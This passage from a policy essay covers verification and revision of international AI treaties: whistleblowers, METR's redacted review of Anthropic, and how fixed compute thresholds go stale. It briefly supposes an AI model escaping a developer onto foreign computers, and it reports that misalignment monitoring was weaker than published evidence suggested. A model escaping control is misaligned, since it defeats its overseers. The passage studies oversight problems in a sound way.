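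Whistleblowers are the nearest equivalent to the author who finds a pirated book, since they can discover a breach without an inspection. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspections, and defectors exposed the secret Soviet biological weapons programme, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024). But the first important defector reached Britain in 1989, 14 years after the treaty took effect. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes simple and ready to use but can't say how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about a breach and how loyal those people are.

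The duties in the hypothetical agreement differ in how easily other members could check them. If a model escapes from a developer in B and reaches computers in A, the computers' owners may notice, so the developer risks exposure if it doesn't report the escape. Inspectors could assess the physical security around model weights. Test results are harder to verify, because inspectors must confirm that the developer tested the same model it is using, and the tests are still unreliable.

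Most specialists think adequate verification is achievable. Baker and colleagues found plausible answers to every practical problem they identified, though many of the devices required don't exist yet. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by Chinese and Western researchers, is more cautious and calls for further research and testing.

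Better tools would also allow less drastic rules. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, points out that a pause on training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, because inspectors can more easily confirm that a building is idle than what its chips are computing. However, Panda notes that political obstacles have hindered nuclear verification more than technical ones.

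One political obstacle is that any method good enough to catch a breach may also reveal secrets. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes to reduce the need for monitoring by having states build AI agents that refuse orders to break a designated treaty. This might reassure a rival about how a government uses its agents, but the rival would still need proof that the government had built all of them that way. The proposal also does little about dangers that arise during training.

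### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, had unusually good access to Anthropic in 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. They held around fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staff numbers. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

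METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence, but readers could not check that evidence.

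The redactions in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report made it more reassuring. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version said AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

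This difference mattered because a doubling was close to the level at which Anthropic's safety policy called for an early warning. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, basing this conclusion on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress.

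METR had found a similar gap in October, when it reviewed the report's section on misalignment, the risk that models pursue goals their developers did not intend. It tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But after seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

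Anthropic had a serious reason for the redactions, and it would apply even more strongly to an inspector from a rival state. The review also took place under favourable conditions, since Anthropic had invited a reviewer from its own country. If an international inspector worked under the same terms, China might receive a finding that an American developer had complied but not the evidence for it, and would then have to trust the inspector.

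An agreement could copy METR's right to disclose whether a conclusion depends on redacted material, so that governments at least know how much they are taking on trust. It could also let each side approve the inspectors. But more access would not remove all doubt. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret it.

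### How quickly a compute threshold goes out of date

Even reliable inspectors would check for the wrong things if the standard were obsolete. AI developers can make a technical standard obsolete within months, whereas the members of the Berne Convention, who need unanimity to revise it, once went twenty years between revisions.

The training threshold is the clearest example of a standard that can go out of date. The 2023 certification plan set it at about 10²⁴ operations, and the EU uses 10²⁵. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶. South Korea's threshold of 10²⁶ would therefore not have covered them.

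Kaplan also wrote that better algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, the computation a developer needs to reach a given capability falls to a sixth after one year and to 1/216 after three. The table applies this rate to a treaty with a fixed threshold of 10²⁵.

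| Years after the treaty takes effect | Operations needed to match a model that first took 10²⁵ | Operations a model just under the threshold would have needed at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²³ | 3.6 × 10²⁶ |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²² | 2.2 × 10²⁷ |

After three years, a developer could stay just below the threshold and train a model as capable as one that would have needed 216 times the threshold amount of computation when the treaty began. The rate of improvement is uncertain and may not last, but even if algorithms improved only threefold a year, the factor would be 27. Algorithmic progress also limits the value of meters inside chips, because by the time they were common, the number of operations they counted would be a much weaker indicator of how dangerous a model was.

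Lowering the threshold every year would keep the same capabilities covered, but it would also bring in more and more developers, including some with modest budgets. Others want to raise it because the largest companies keep using more computation. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold to 10²⁶. The two camps disagree about what the threshold is for. A threshold meant to cover every model above a fixed level of danger has to fall as algorithms improve, while one meant to cover only the few most advanced models has to rise as those models grow.

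Researchers also disagree about how often to revise the threshold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* reports one proposal for a yearly meeting in Geneva and another for revisions as often as "every couple of months". If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the computation needed for a given capability halves in less than five months, so a threshold revised only once a year would soon be outdated. Members could instead agree on a formula that lowers the threshold automatically as measured efficiency improves, but they would also have to agree on how to measure efficiency.

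### Changing standards without a new treaty

Shipping treaties use a faster method, *tacit acceptance*. Amendments to the 1960 Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea took effect only after two-thirds of its members had accepted them, which proved too slow. The 1974 version counts silence as consent for most technical rules. A committee adopts a change by a two-thirds vote, and it takes effect on a set date unless objections come from more than a third of the members, or from members that together have at least half of the world's merchant shipping. A state that objects is not bound by the change.

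The process still takes at least 18 months after the vote. At sixfold yearly gains, a compute threshold would by then be out of date by a factor of nearly 15. The rule on shipping tonnage would also need an AI equivalent, such as a country's share of the world's advanced chips. If the United States held more than half of them, it alone could block any change.

The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer has a quicker procedure, called *adjustment*, for tightening controls on chemicals it already covers. Members try to reach consensus, but if they fail, they can decide by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developed and developing countries. The decision binds every member six months after official notice, and none can opt out. The 1987 treaty required developed countries to halve their use of CFCs. Through adjustments in 1990 and 1992, members tightened this to a near-total phase-out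 by 1996.

Adding a new group of chemicals requires a full amendment, which each state must ratify. Members added HFCs, a group of refrigerants, in 2016, and the United States ratified the change six years later. An AI agreement could divide its rules in the same way, using adjustments to update compute thresholds and test methods, and requiring ratification to add a new category of danger. MIRI suggests that the numbers in its draft treaty could also stay out of the main text, and compares them to the details of nuclear inspections, which each country settles separately with the IAEA.

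Both procedures can bind a state to a rule that its legislature never approved. A parliament might ratify an agreement that covered three national companies and find two years later that it covered forty. The United States and China would also worry that countries without frontier developers could outvote them. Supporters can answer that states accept the procedure when they join and can leave. But if leaving is the only protection, an unpopular adjustment could lead one of the agreement's most important members to withdraw.

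American law also makes it harder to keep the standards current. In 2006 a federal appeals court in Washington held that later decisions by the Montreal Protocol's members on exemptions for the pesticide methyl bromide were not binding law in the United States. It warned that treating them as law would raise constitutional questions about delegating lawmaking power to an international body. Congress could reduce the problem by authorising an American regulator to adopt each change, but the regulator could also decline to do so.

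A compromise for the hypothetical agreement would combine a short deadline with a right to object:

> Article 8. Members may change the compute threshold and the required test methods by a two-thirds vote that includes most of the members whose developers train covered models. The change binds each member after 90 days unless that member objects within 60 days.

If only the United States and China had such developers, each would have a veto, because "most" of two is both. With more such members, the others could go ahead without a reluctant one. If B objected to a lower threshold, A could use the exception to Article 1 to examine B's newly covered models more strictly than its own. B would not have to adopt the threshold, but its exporters would face the stricter examination. This would not help A with models that B's companies used only at home.

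Members would also have to write each change into national law within the 90 days. If B had put 10²⁵ in a statute, its parliament would have to vote on every revision. The EU avoids this by letting the Commission update its threshold, and an AI agreement could require every member to give its regulator the same power.
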